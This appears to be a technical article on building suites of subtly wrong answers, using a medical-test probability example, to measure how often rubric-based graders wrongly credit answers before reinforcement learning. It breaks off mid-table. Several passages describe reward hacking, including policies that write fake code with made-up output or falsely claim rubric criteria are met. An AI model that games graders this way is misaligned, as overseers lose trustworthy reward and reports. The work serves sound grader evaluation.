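# Constructing realistic, subtly wrong answers to test graders before training

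## What a grader validation suite tests and where its wrong answers come from

Developers shape much of a language model's final behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model in training (the policy) writes several answers to a question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For arithmetic or programming, a simple program can score answers by comparing them with a known answer or running tests. No such program exists for a question about how to treat a patient, so developers can use a second language model, the grader, to check the answer against a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that the grader goes through one by one, sometimes with a reference answer as well.

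Graders make mistakes, and the policy learns from them. To find out how often a grader goes wrong, developers run it before training on a validation suite, a fixed set of answers with trusted labels. This is similar to mutation testing in software, where engineers plant faults in a program and count how many its tests catch. *RubricCraft* (2026) makes the same comparison, describing a rubric as a test in natural language and its error rates as the equivalent of that count. If the suite's wrong answers are ones that hardly any grader would accept, a good result reveals very little about the grader.

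### From rubric to reward

In an invented example, a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of people with the disease) and 95% specificity (it is negative for 95% of people without it), and 2% of the population has the disease. The question is what a positive result means and what the clinician should do next.

Of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 without it, 49 also test positive. The probability of disease after a positive result is therefore 18 / (18 + 49), about 27%. The clinician should order a second test rather than treat on that figure, preferably a test that works differently, so that whatever caused a false positive the first time does not cause another. If the second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first test's, another positive would raise the probability to about 87%, and a negative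 would lower it to about 4%.

| Criterion | What the answer must do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Give the probability as about 27% | 5 |
| Prevalence | Use the 2% prevalence to derive the figure | 4 |
| Assumptions | State that the 2% and the quoted accuracy apply to this patient | 2 |
| Second test | Advise a confirmatory test before treatment, and warn that the same test may repeat its error | 4 |

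Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned lists of this kind into rewards for questions in medicine and science. The grader returns 1 or 0 for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is the grader's verdict on it. An answer that leaves out only the assumptions earns 13/15, or 0.87. Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which gave their best results overall. With this method, a validation suite can check only the overall rating,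 because the grader gives no separate verdicts.

One flawed answer to the example derives the 27% correctly and states its assumptions. It then tells the clinician to repeat the same test and start treatment if the result is positive again, because the chance of two false positives in a row is only 0.25%. That figure (5% of 5%) assumes independent errors, but a substance in the patient's blood that caused one false positive will probably cause another. Even if the errors were independent, the probability of disease after a second positive would be 87%, not 99.75%. The answer deserves 11 of 15 points, but a grader that only checks for a recommendation to test again gives it all 15.

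The false pass does damage because training compares each answer's score with the others in its group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in both of these studies, the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Answers above the mean become more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose a group holds four answers: the flawed one, a perfect one, and two that give sound advice but omit the assumptions. With correct grading, the flawed answer earns 11 points, the perfect one 15, and the other two 13 each. The mean is 13, so training pushes the policy away from the flawed answer. With the one false pass, the flawed answer earns 15 and the mean rises to 14, so training pushes the policy towards the flawed answer and away from the two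 with sound advice. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports this kind of reversal from replays of recorded groups. A grader could still give credit for a criterion after the text that supported it was deleted, and removing credit for absent content could flip the sign of the training signal.

### Why a repeated false pass is worse than a single one

Four undeserved points slightly raise one model's score in a one-off evaluation, but in training they also reinforce whatever earned them. This does more harm when the grader's errors are systematic, because they depend on some property of the answer that the policy can learn to produce. The policy can't learn to cause random errors, since they are unrelated to what the answer contains.

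Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic checker errors. They trained small models on long decimal sums, which can be checked exactly, and corrupted the checker in chosen ways. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left final accuracy about the same. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English mostly caused delay, since one model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false passes did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right number, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, report 0.6% accuracy in that case, against 85.6% with a clean checker.

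Egashira and colleagues also found that a low false-pass rate before training does not guarantee a good result. They cut the zone of "close enough" answers in half, keeping only the side above or below the true value. The checker made fewer false passes at the start, but training ended up worse because the error pushed the policy steadily in one direction.

These tasks are sums with a planted trigger, so applying the findings to rubrics requires separate evidence, and some exists. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, under a weak rubric grader, a growing share of the credit the policy newly earned was undeserved. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even where the requested derivation was missing. In the invented example, such an answer would claim to have stated all its assumptions but state none.

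Not every false pass grows like this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied unit tests that accidentally let wrong programs through. They report that these leaks inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems. Their explanation is that harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. That seems right, so a suite should record which kinds of wrong answer get through, as well as how many.

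### Two error rates, and why good answers belong in the suite

The false-pass rate is the share of flawed variants (the wrong answers in the suite) that the grader gives undeserved credit. The false-fail rate is the share of good answers that it denies deserved credit. Developers can compute both rates for whole answers or for each criterion. With a rubric, computing them for each criterion is more useful, since the flawed answer above deserves credit on three of the four criteria.

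Published error rates may use a different denominator from the false-pass rate used here. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave wrong credit in 10.3% of medical verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%. For GPT-5, the figures were 4.4% and 3.0%. For each model, the two error rates and the agreement rate add up to 100%, so the error rates are shares of all verdicts. If half of the criteria deserved no credit, GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% would correspond to a false-pass rate of 20.6%.

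A suite made only of wrong answers has an obvious hole. A grader that fails everything has no false passes at all, and it is useless as a reward, because every answer in the group gets the same score and the policy learns nothing. Good answers act as controls against this. The risk is real: Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that passed only 2.0% of synthetically corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Youden's index combines the two rates:

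$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-fail rate}$$

That reward model scores about 0.59. A grader that passes everything or fails everything scores 0. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, which also prevents a grader from scoring well by always giving the same verdict.

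When a flawed answer is derived from a correct one, the correct answer also helps show whether the grader detected the error. If the grader withholds the advice points from both, it is penalizing something other than the error. The correct answers should also vary in form. "About 27%", "18 in 67" and "a little over one in four" are all correct, and a grader that accepts only the first will train the policy to use that particular wording.

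### Why crude wrong answers tell little

The easiest wrong answers to collect are off-topic, empty or absurd, but a grader's success on them is little evidence that it will catch others. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. When the agent acted on the wrong patient, the benchmark's own grader caught all 60 cases, and language-model judges caught 98%. When the agent skipped a laboratory check, the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 cases. Its detection rate over all faults was still 91%, which would satisfy many developers and hide this failure. The failure also matters outside planted cases, because among 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted, a separate checker flagged nine in which the agent had never retrieved the result its decision rested on.

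Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 criteria that rubric graders had wrongly credited and found three recurring patterns: the grader accepts part of a compound criterion, treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it, or accepts a related idea in place of the required one. An off-topic answer can trigger hardly any of these errors because, unlike the answer that recommends repeating the same test, it contains neither part of a compound criterion nor a related idea. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found similar leniency towards real students' mathematics: judges gave too many marks to solutions with plausible reasoning or a correct final result, and in two of the cases it describes, the judge did so even after identifying the student's key error.

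So the flawed variants have to be near misses. Their errors must be subtle (hard to detect), but they can have any severity (how much they should lower the score). Acting on the wrong patient, for example, is as severe as an error can be, but graders detect it immediately.

The suite should still include a few crude answers, because a grader's failure on them is informative even if a pass is not. Gupta and Joshi summarise tests of 2024 models in which single symbols or stock openings got wrong answers past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and past GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. The weakness can still matter in training. In more recent work with one judge, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. Those judges decided whether an answer was right without a rubric, so graders that use one may behave differently, but the check takes almost no effort.

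### Three sources of near misses

The first source is an expert who writes the error. In the invented example, a statistician who has watched clinicians misread repeat tests could write the flawed answer above in a few minutes and mark the exact criterion it fails. The same person supplies the label, and ideally a second expert confirms it. This takes specialist time, and the second reading matters because experts can disagree. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), two clinical reviewers judged each of 117 planted medical errors and agreed in only 69.2% of cases on whether the error would change diagnosis or management.

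A language model can plant the errors instead. This takes little effort, but checking the results takes much more. Developers give the model a good answer and ask for a version that is worse in a particular way. Gunjal and colleagues did this with clinician-approved answers from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Their model planned how to degrade each answer, wrote the worse version and listed the text it had added and removed. People then screened the results by hand, which left 3,027 pairs. Labeling the new answer as worse assumes at first that the model followed the instruction. In the invented example, a model told to alter one number might double the false-positive rate to 10% and arrive at 16%, which is wrong, but other edits are harmless or even correct. Farrow and colleagues put their variants through a programmatic check and a language-model check, and clinical reviewers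 still judged about a fifth of the time that the remaining error would not change diagnosis or management.

The third source is the policy itself. Developers sample its answers to real questions and keep the wrong ones, so the errors occur naturally. A policy might leave out the prevalence, compute 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), and report a 95% chance of disease. Samples are easy to get but unlabeled, so someone has to check each answer for errors, though it may have none. Mahmoud and colleagues drew on about 3,200 expert pass/fail labels in each of two fields to cover only 100 questions per field. Automatic labels are cheaper but less certain. In *RubricEval* (2026), an automatic procedure agreed with human annotators on 85.0% of a sample of 160 criterion-level verdicts. With labels of that quality, a difference of a few points between two graders could easily come from errors in the labels.

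## Errors written by experts

An expert can plant an error that leaves every number in the answer correct. In the invented example, a statistician could keep the good answer's derivation of 27% and its statement of assumptions, then replace the advice about the second test with this:

> Repeat the test before starting treatment. If the second result is also positive, the probability of disease rises to about 87%, which is high enough to treat.

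The arithmetic is right, but the 87% figure holds only if errors in the two results are independent, and the answer omits that condition. If half of the 49 healthy people who tested positive the first time do so again, along with about 16.2 of the 18 who have the disease, the probability is 16.2 / 40.7, or about 40%. A clinician who follows the advice would then treat more healthy people than sick ones.

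This variant should score 11 of 15 points, the same as the earlier one that arrived at 99.75%, and it fails the same criterion. A grader could catch the earlier variant by redoing the sum, but here the sum is correct. A reference answer may also give 87%, with the condition attached, so a grader that compares numbers will find a match. A grader that fails the 99.75% variant and passes this one is probably checking arithmetic and ignoring the missing warning.

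The statistician also has to decide the correct label. The assumptions criterion requires only a statement that the 2% and the quoted accuracy apply to this patient, and the variant includes one, so it meets the criterion. A grader that spots the independence problem and also deducts the two points for this criterion has found the real error but made a false fail. Someone without statistical training could easily get this label wrong.

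### From misleading summaries to tampered code

Researchers were paying people to write deliberately wrong answers before rubric rewards existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. OpenAI's contractors wrote an honest summary of one aspect of a passage and then a deliberately misleading one. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that took readers a long time to notice. For instance, it could contradict a hard-to-find detail or leave out an important one that was easy to overlook. The contractors also wrote the criticism that a careful reader should make, usually one per summary.

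The researchers used that written criticism to measure how often reviewers found the intended flaw. Other contractors reviewed the summaries with no time limit, and the writers checked whether each review covered the flaw. Reviewers working alone found it 27% of the time, even though the writers had aimed for severe flaws. Reviewers who saw the model's suggestions found it 45% of the time. Reviewers also found valid flaws that nobody had planned, about 0.18 per summary without assistance. In a validation suite, a grader may mark an answer down for an unplanned flaw and appear to have caught the planted one.

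Two years later, OpenAI researchers applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes criticisms of programs. Most of its training data came from a procedure they called tampering. The contractors who did it had a median of five years' experience with Python, by their own account, and they worked on answers that ChatGPT had given to programming requests:

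1. The contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug. In the paper's illustration, a function that should build a list of separate empty lists instead repeats one list many times, so a change to any of them changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor runs a critic model on the altered code and checks whether its criticisms mention the bug.
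4. If the critic misses the bug in at least one of three samples, the contractor submits it. If the critic catches it every time, the contractor makes the bug trickier and tries again.

The researchers did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but they still found that collecting bugs this way made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. The rule is also fairly lenient. If a critic catches a certain bug 80% of the time and its samples are independent, it has a 49% chance of missing the bug at least once in three tries, so a persistent contractor could get such a bug through without changing it much.

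The target also moved. The team updated the critic twice over several months of collection, so some bugs had to get past ChatGPT and others past an early version of CriticGPT. A developer who copies the procedure should record which critic each variant faced, since "missed by the critic" means something different after an update. (Selecting variants by what a critic misses also affects any error rate measured on them.)

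### Why the researchers preferred planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on criticisms of ChatGPT's unaltered answers to train CriticGPT. Many of those answers have no serious problem to criticise. Contractors may be unable to tell whether a critic's obscure claim is true, and they may miss something important that the critic also missed. Style also affects which of two criticisms people prefer, which can make a critic look better than it is.

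Contractors reviewing the criticisms agreed more often about whether a criticism mentioned a particular planted bug than about whether it was good, which is a much broader question. They also agreed more about which of two criticisms was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse, according to an automated evaluation with GPT-4. The researchers suspected that the low agreement between reviewers was to blame.

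The same reasoning applies to a rubric grader, except that a program can check its output if the expert has recorded which criterion's verdict should change. A rubric grader returns a verdict for each criterion, whereas a critic writes prose, and someone has to decide whether that prose describes the bug. For the 87% variant, the program checks whether the second-test criterion got 1 or 0.

The expert's description of the bug is worth keeping because a grader can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. It might, for example, withhold the four points because the answer didn't name the second test. If the grader explains its verdicts, a reviewer can compare the explanation with the expert's description.

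### Looking for traces of the edit

An edit can also leave surface clues that let a grader spot the altered answer without understanding it. A contractor's variable names may not match the model's, or the rewritten passage may be shorter than the text around it. To check for such clues, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers of several sizes to distinguish tampered code from untouched code, weighting both equally. The small classifiers did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. The researchers took this as confirmation that there was no trivial way to detect the planted bugs.

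That conclusion is fair for crude traces, since even a small model could have learned to use a difference in length or naming habits. The larger models' success is harder to interpret because they may have detected the bugs themselves or only fainter signs of editing, and an accuracy figure can't distinguish the two. The researchers also added a lot of other good and bad code to the training data to get the best classifier they could, so the classifier was partly a general bug detector.

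In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics, which are models that look for bugs, still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This offers some support for using such bugs in a test suite, where a grader should be able to find each planted error, but only by reading carefully.

Answers in prose need a stricter check than code does, because an expert's writing differs from a model's in more ways. One option is to have the expert make harmless edits too. In the invented example, the statistician could rewrite the good answer's advice in two sentences: "Confirm the result with a different kind of test before starting treatment. The same test may repeat whatever error it made the first time." If the grader marks this version down too, it is reacting to the editing. Saunders and colleagues had a partial safeguard, since the same contractor wrote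 both the honest summary and the misleading one. A suite of only a hundred or so variants is too small to train a good classifier on, but controls like these work at any size.

### How much of the writing experts do

Many data sets described as expert-annotated contain few errors written by experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, March 2025) shows how broadly the term is used. It is a collection of five data sets built for research on how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones. Each set contains long answers, some of them flawed, with information about the errors.

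| Data set | Subject | Size | Where the flaws came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted them and experts revised most |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computing, finance | 95 questions | GPT-4 planted them in experts' solutions and the researchers revised them |
| Python650 | Competition programming | 648 problems, about half with flawed code | GPT-4 planted them and test cases confirmed them |
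| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions, 222 with reliable labels | GPT-4 made them while answering, and clinicians described them |
| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, surgery, the constructed language Lojban | 452 arguments | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for right and wrong answers, and experts marked the bad sentences |

Only GPQA Diamond Plus comes close to the statistician's work on the 87% variant. Seventeen of its 20 experts had completed a PhD in a relevant field. Recchia and colleagues asked them for errors that could fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. Each solution had to end in a wrong answer, and its first error had to be clear enough for other experts to agree on which step contained it. The experts modified 165 of GPT-4's drafts and accepted 33 unchanged. For some of the multiple-choice questions, they could not build a good deceptive argument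 until one of the options was changed.

There was less agreement about the first error than the instructions were meant to produce. When the researchers gave a language model the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error, its description matched the expert's in 73.8% of GPQA Diamond Plus cases and 92.6% of Modified TheoremQA cases. Some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes, but Recchia and colleagues also see them as a sign that the location of an error can be ambiguous even when both solutions are known. A conceptual error often has no single location. In the 87% variant, one reader might place it at "repeat the test", where the clinician goes wrong, and another at "about 87%", where the hidden assumption enters. A rubric makes this less of a problem, because both readers would mark the answer as failing the same criterion.

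Medical researchers have saved expert effort by reusing errors that experts wrote for another purpose. In *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions from medical licensing examinations, picked one plausible wrong option for each, and used language models to write it into a clinical note in place of the right one. Exam writers choose wrong options to tempt candidates who half know the subject, so these errors are already close to the right answer. But they cover only what the exams test. The English set had no errors of physiology, histology, anatomy or epidemiology until clinicians supplied cases. Epidemiology errors here include the misuse of statistical tools, so the 87% variant is of a type that clinicians had to add.

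Two clinicians reviewed every item. In the English test set, 7.5% of the items had the wrong error type, mostly through confusion between "management" and "treatment". In the Arabic set, clinical review found problems in about 12% of the data, including outdated procedures. A developer reporting a grader's results by error type should therefore define the types so that two experts would sort the same variant the same way.

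### Planted errors in radiology, law and science

*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) started from 256 anonymised hospital radiology reports. A board-certified radiologist and a fourth-year resident made four flawed copies of each, 1,024 in all. Each copy contained one error: a finding in the wrong place, a physical impossibility, a contradiction that affected the diagnosis, or unsuitable advice. Two other radiologists independently checked that each error was plausible and could have clinical consequences.

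The two language models did worst on the errors that radiologists would find easiest. One planted error was an impossible finding, "metal calcifications" in the brain, which the researchers say any radiologist would recognise immediately. GPT-4.1 flagged between 34% and 48% of reports with an impossible finding, depending on the type of scan, and between 72% and 85% of those with unsuitable advice. Both models were more than a year old when the study appeared, and the researchers used a plain prompt, so these rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. The pattern should still worry anyone who relies on an expert to judge how subtle a variant is, because an error that looks obvious to a specialist may be hard for a grader to catch.

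The study had no error-free reports as controls. If GPT-4.1 also flagged 30% of unaltered MRI reports, its 34% detection rate for impossible MRI findings would be barely better than chance. The error types can still be compared with each other, because all four were added to the same 256 reports, and a general tendency to flag those reports would affect each type about equally. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of all the reports but also named the right type of error in only 48.2%, so some of its flags may have had nothing to do with the planted error.

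*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* describes a set that includes 20 reports with no planted errors as controls. Wrongly failing one of them raises the false-fail rate by five percentage points. A resident planted errors in another 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists decided by consensus which to keep, leaving 397 errors. Each flawed report contains two to seven errors, which may be realistic but suits a rubric grader only if the errors fall under different criteria. Two errors under the same criterion produce one failed verdict, and nobody can tell which of them the grader noticed.

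Planted errors also have to be detectable from what the grader can see, or even realistic ones can't test the grader. One of the radiologists' examples moves a lesion from the right frontal lobe to the left. A reader who has only the text can catch this only if another sentence in the report gives the correct side. In the invented example, the grader can detect the error using the prevalence and accuracy given in the question and general knowledge of laboratory tests.

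Sets of hand-planted errors in science can be very small. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review*, a 2025 survey, describes a 2024 experiment by Liu and Shah on 13 computer science papers, each with one deliberate technical error. Language models found seven. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 25% to 81%, which is compatible with a poor reviewer or a good one. Researchers who wanted larger sets have automated the planting. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a software pipeline to produce more than 7,500 altered legal contracts, and *FLAWS* (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate errors in scientific papers.

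### What the expert's time buys

The best reason to pay experts to write errors is that they already know what is wrong with each answer and can label it. Labelling an answer that somebody else got wrong means working out the right answer first, which specialists find hard. For Adversarial MedQA, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and still agreed with the official exam key only a little more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues had chosen the questions because they were hard for GPT-4, and some of the disagreement may come from differences between British and American practice. Someone who starts from a good answer and adds a known error avoids most of this work.

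Having experts write the errors doesn't remove all of the checking, because a second expert still has to confirm that the variant is wrong and that the base answer was right. At 29 minutes per answer, two independent reviews of 200 variants would take about 193 hours, not counting the time to write them. A large company can produce more. The token counts that McAleese and colleagues give for their training data imply about 7,300 tampered answers. Most developers will have far fewer, and even a thousand leaves few examples of each type of error. The radiologists had 48 X-ray reports with an impossible finding, so the confidence interval for GPT-4.1's detection rate on them is wide, from 33% to 62%.

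The second expert should see good and flawed answers mixed together, without knowing the proportions. Partway through the work on Adversarial MedQA, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who reviewed the whole set, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%). The other reviewers' overall rate of agreement did not change. This evidence is weak, and the questions before and after the announcement were different, but blinding the expert takes no extra work.

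Experts' habits are a harder problem than cost, because more hours from the same person won't fix them. Two people wrote all 1,024 radiology errors. A statistician who cares about independence will plant independence errors, and after 30 of them the suite measures how well the grader handles that one kind of mistake. The number of writers therefore matters as well as the number of variants. Breaking results down by writer would show whether a grader's low false-pass rate depends on one person's style. Saunders and colleagues asked their contractors to vary the kinds of flaw, which is worth copying, but people can only plant errors that occur to them.

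Errors written by experts may still differ from the policy's own. An expert knows how clinicians misread repeat tests, but a language model may make a different kind of mistake, perhaps claiming to have stated assumptions that it never stated. McAleese and colleagues partly addressed this by having contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's own answers, so that everything around the bug was typical of the model. The contractors still invented the bugs, and the researchers list this among the main limitations of their work, noting that inserted bugs are distributed quite differently from a model's natural errors. Developers can narrow the gap by using the policy's good answers as base answers and showing the experts some of its real mistakes before they write. McAleese and colleagues also proposed training models to insert the errors, which they thought could plausibly produce subtly wrong code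 closer to what the assistant normally writes.

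## Errors inserted by language models

Any capable language model can insert errors without special training, although some researchers use reinforcement learning to train models to write convincing wrong answers. Given a good answer and the name of a mistake, a model will return a fluent variant in seconds. However, the variant may contain two errors or none, or be reworded so much that nobody can tell what a grader reacted to, so most of the procedure below consists of checking the variants.

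### The procedure

1. Take a base answer that an expert has checked against every criterion.
2. Pick a criterion that the answer meets and a type of error that would make it fail.
3. Ask a model to rewrite the answer with that error and no other, leaving unrelated text word for word as it was.
4. Carry the error through: find every statement that depends on the altered one and change it to match.
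5. Compare the two texts with a program that marks the differences. Each difference should be the error itself or one of its consequences. Undo any other change, or discard the variant.
6. Mix the variant with untouched answers and give them to a reviewer who doesn't know which are which. Ask for a verdict on every criterion and the location of any error. If the reviewer misses the planted error, describe it and ask whether it is real.
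7. Record the correct verdict on every criterion, including those the edit left alone, with the original text, the new text and a description of the error.

The record in step 7 determines what counts as a false pass. Let $B_v$ be the set of criteria that variant $v$ fails because of the edit, and let $g_j(v)$ be 1 if the grader gives credit for criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{false-pass rate} = \frac{\sum_v \sum_{j \in B_v} g_j(v)}{\sum_v |B_v|}$$

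Only the broken criteria count, because a variant usually still meets most of the others.

In the invented example, the base answer counts 18 true positives and 49 false ones and arrives at 27%. Suppose the developer picks the prevalence criterion and asks for a rate applied to the wrong group. The model applies the 5% false-positive rate to everyone, sick or well:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.068} \approx 26.5\%$$

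The method is wrong because a sick person can't have a false positive. The number is nearly right because almost everyone tested is healthy, so the mistake adds only one false positive per thousand people. A grader that compares the number with a reference answer will probably miss the error. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same method would give 90% instead of about 95%.

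This variant is hard to label. Its figure of 26.5% meets the figure criterion, "about 27%", on any ordinary reading. The error belongs under the prevalence criterion, which requires the answer to use the 2% prevalence to derive the figure. The variant does use the 2% to count the people with the disease, but it applies the false-positive rate to everyone instead of only the 98% without the disease. One expert might pass it and another fail it, and until they agree, nobody can call a grader's pass false. The developer could improve the rubric by rewording the criterion to say that the false-positive rate applies only to people without the disease. The variant would then clearly lose four points and score 11 of 15.

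### Choosing the type of error

Asking a model simply to "make this answer worse" leaves the choice of error to the model, which may keep choosing the same kind. Naming the type gives the developer control over the mix. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, did this on a large scale to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. They took correct solutions from an existing set of mathematics problems and had GPT-4o rewrite them, with a different prompt for each type of error. The finished benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps. Its eight types of flaw, with about 750 solutions each, carry over to the invented example fairly well:

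| Type of flaw | How it could appear in the invented example |
|---|---|
| False statement | Gives the false-positive rate as 10% |
| Contradiction between steps | Derives 27%, then calls the disease more likely than not |
| Rule that does not apply here | Multiplies 5% by 5% for two tests that share a cause of error |
| False statement made with great confidence | Says there is no doubt that a positive result means a 95% chance of disease |
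| Missing condition | Quotes 87% after two positives without requiring independent errors |
| Subtly altered statement | Says that 90% of people who test positive have the disease |
| Redundant step | Works out the 27% twice |
| Circular reasoning | Uses the 27% to find the number of false positives, then uses that number to find the 27% |

A redundant step doesn't make an answer wrong, so an answer with one belongs among the good answers unless the rubric penalises length. A correct answer that works out the 27% twice should still earn all 15 points, and marking it down is a false fail. Song and colleagues also included 165 correct solutions that use a different method, and most models handled these almost perfectly.

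Five volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark. They judged the change correct and reasonable in over 92% of cases, and in over 98% the new text differed from the original. That is good enough for comparing 25 models, but it would be a problem when measuring a good grader. If 8% of the "wrong" variants contained no real error, a perfect grader would appear to have a false-pass rate of 8%. Distinguishing a grader with a 3% false-pass rate from one with a 6% rate requires much more accurate labels, so step 6 applies to every variant instead of a sample.

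Most of the models in the benchmark date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the results still show that some models approved most steps, right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B, an open process reward model, judged 95.5% of the correct steps accurately but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%. For both models, accuracy on correct steps was a poor guide to their ability to find errors.

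Song and colleagues also compared seven process reward models on a more practical task, choosing the best of eight sampled solutions. The models' ranking on this task had almost no correlation with their ranking on planted errors (−0.05). This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the models' average scores for choosing solutions all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, too close together to rank reliably. Still, a grader's score on planted errors measures how well it detects those errors and doesn't show whether they resemble a model's own mistakes.

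### Carrying the error through

A model asked to change one thing may leave the rest of the answer contradicting the change. If it changes only the last line of the base answer to 18 / 68, the earlier text still lists 49 healthy people who test positive, and 18 plus 49 is 67. A grader could catch this by adding two numbers, without knowing anything about false positives.

To carry the error through, the model has to replace the sentence about the 980 healthy people with one saying that the test gives a false positive in 5% of people, or 50 of the 1,000. The total becomes 68 and the result 26.5%. If the answer goes on to give the probability after a second positive test, that has to change too. Someone who misapplied the rate once would probably do it again:

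$$\frac{0.265 \times 0.90}{0.265 \times 0.90 + 0.05} \approx 83\%$$

The correct figure is 87%. Leaving it in place would make the answer use the wrong method in one paragraph and the right one in the next. No simple check of the numbers would reveal this inconsistency, because the correct method starting from 26.5% also gives about 87%.

Carrying an error through an answer can make it fail more than one criterion. Suppose the planted error is to ignore prevalence and report a 95% chance of disease. A clinician who believed that figure might reasonably start treatment at once, so a consistent answer would drop the advice about a second test and fail the figure, prevalence and second-test criteria. The answer could also keep the advice, since recommending another test at 95% is cautious but not contradictory. That version is better for testing one part of the rubric at a time. Both versions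 are usable if the record lists every criterion whose result changed.

For longer answers, the developer can delete everything after the altered step and have the model write the rest again. The new text follows naturally from the error, which is hard to achieve by patching individual sentences. But the model may notice and correct the error, or add unintended ones. Comparing the new answer with the original also stops being useful after the altered step, because all the later text is different, so someone has to judge every criterion again. Direct comparisons of the two methods seem to be lacking, but patching is probably better for a short answer with a few linked numbers, while rewriting is probably better for a long argument with too many consequences to trace.

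Developers also have to decide whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong one counts as wrong. In PRMBench, the average solution has 13.4 steps, the first wrong one comes at about step 8, and about two steps are labelled as errors. Most steps after the first error must therefore be labelled correct. These steps may not depend on the error, or the labels may mark only where an error enters. School examiners face the same choice when a student works correctly from an earlier wrong figure. In the invented example, the 83% is wrong only because of the first mistake, so a rubric that scored it separately would need a rule for whether it loses points.

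Contradictions between steps were not reliably easier to detect than false statements, at least for the models of 2024. PRMBench scores the two separately, on a scale where random guessing scores 50. People scored about 85 on each. GPT-4o scored 69.7 on contradictions and 72.0 on false statements, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 67.7 and 74.5. QwQ-Preview-32B, an open reasoning model, did better on contradictions, with 72.3 against 67.4. When a grader does flag an error that creates a contradiction, a developer can't tell whether it understood the error or only detected that two numbers disagreed.

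### An audit of a rubric grader

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used constructed bad answers to audit a grader they had built to train a model that answers questions about images. The grader reads only text. If a criterion has an exact answer, such as a number or an option letter, the grader extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with a target that the grader never sees. For other criteria, the grader itself awards no credit, half credit or full credit.

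The researchers took the 1,000 examples in the grader's test set, kept the regular responses, and built 1,000 bad ones, 250 of each of four kinds. The adversarial kind aims to earn credit without giving the right answer. The researchers then repeated the audit with each of the grader's safeguards removed in turn:

| False-positive rate by kind of response | Normal setting | Grader sees the image | Grader sees the targets | No comparison by program |
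|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| No final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
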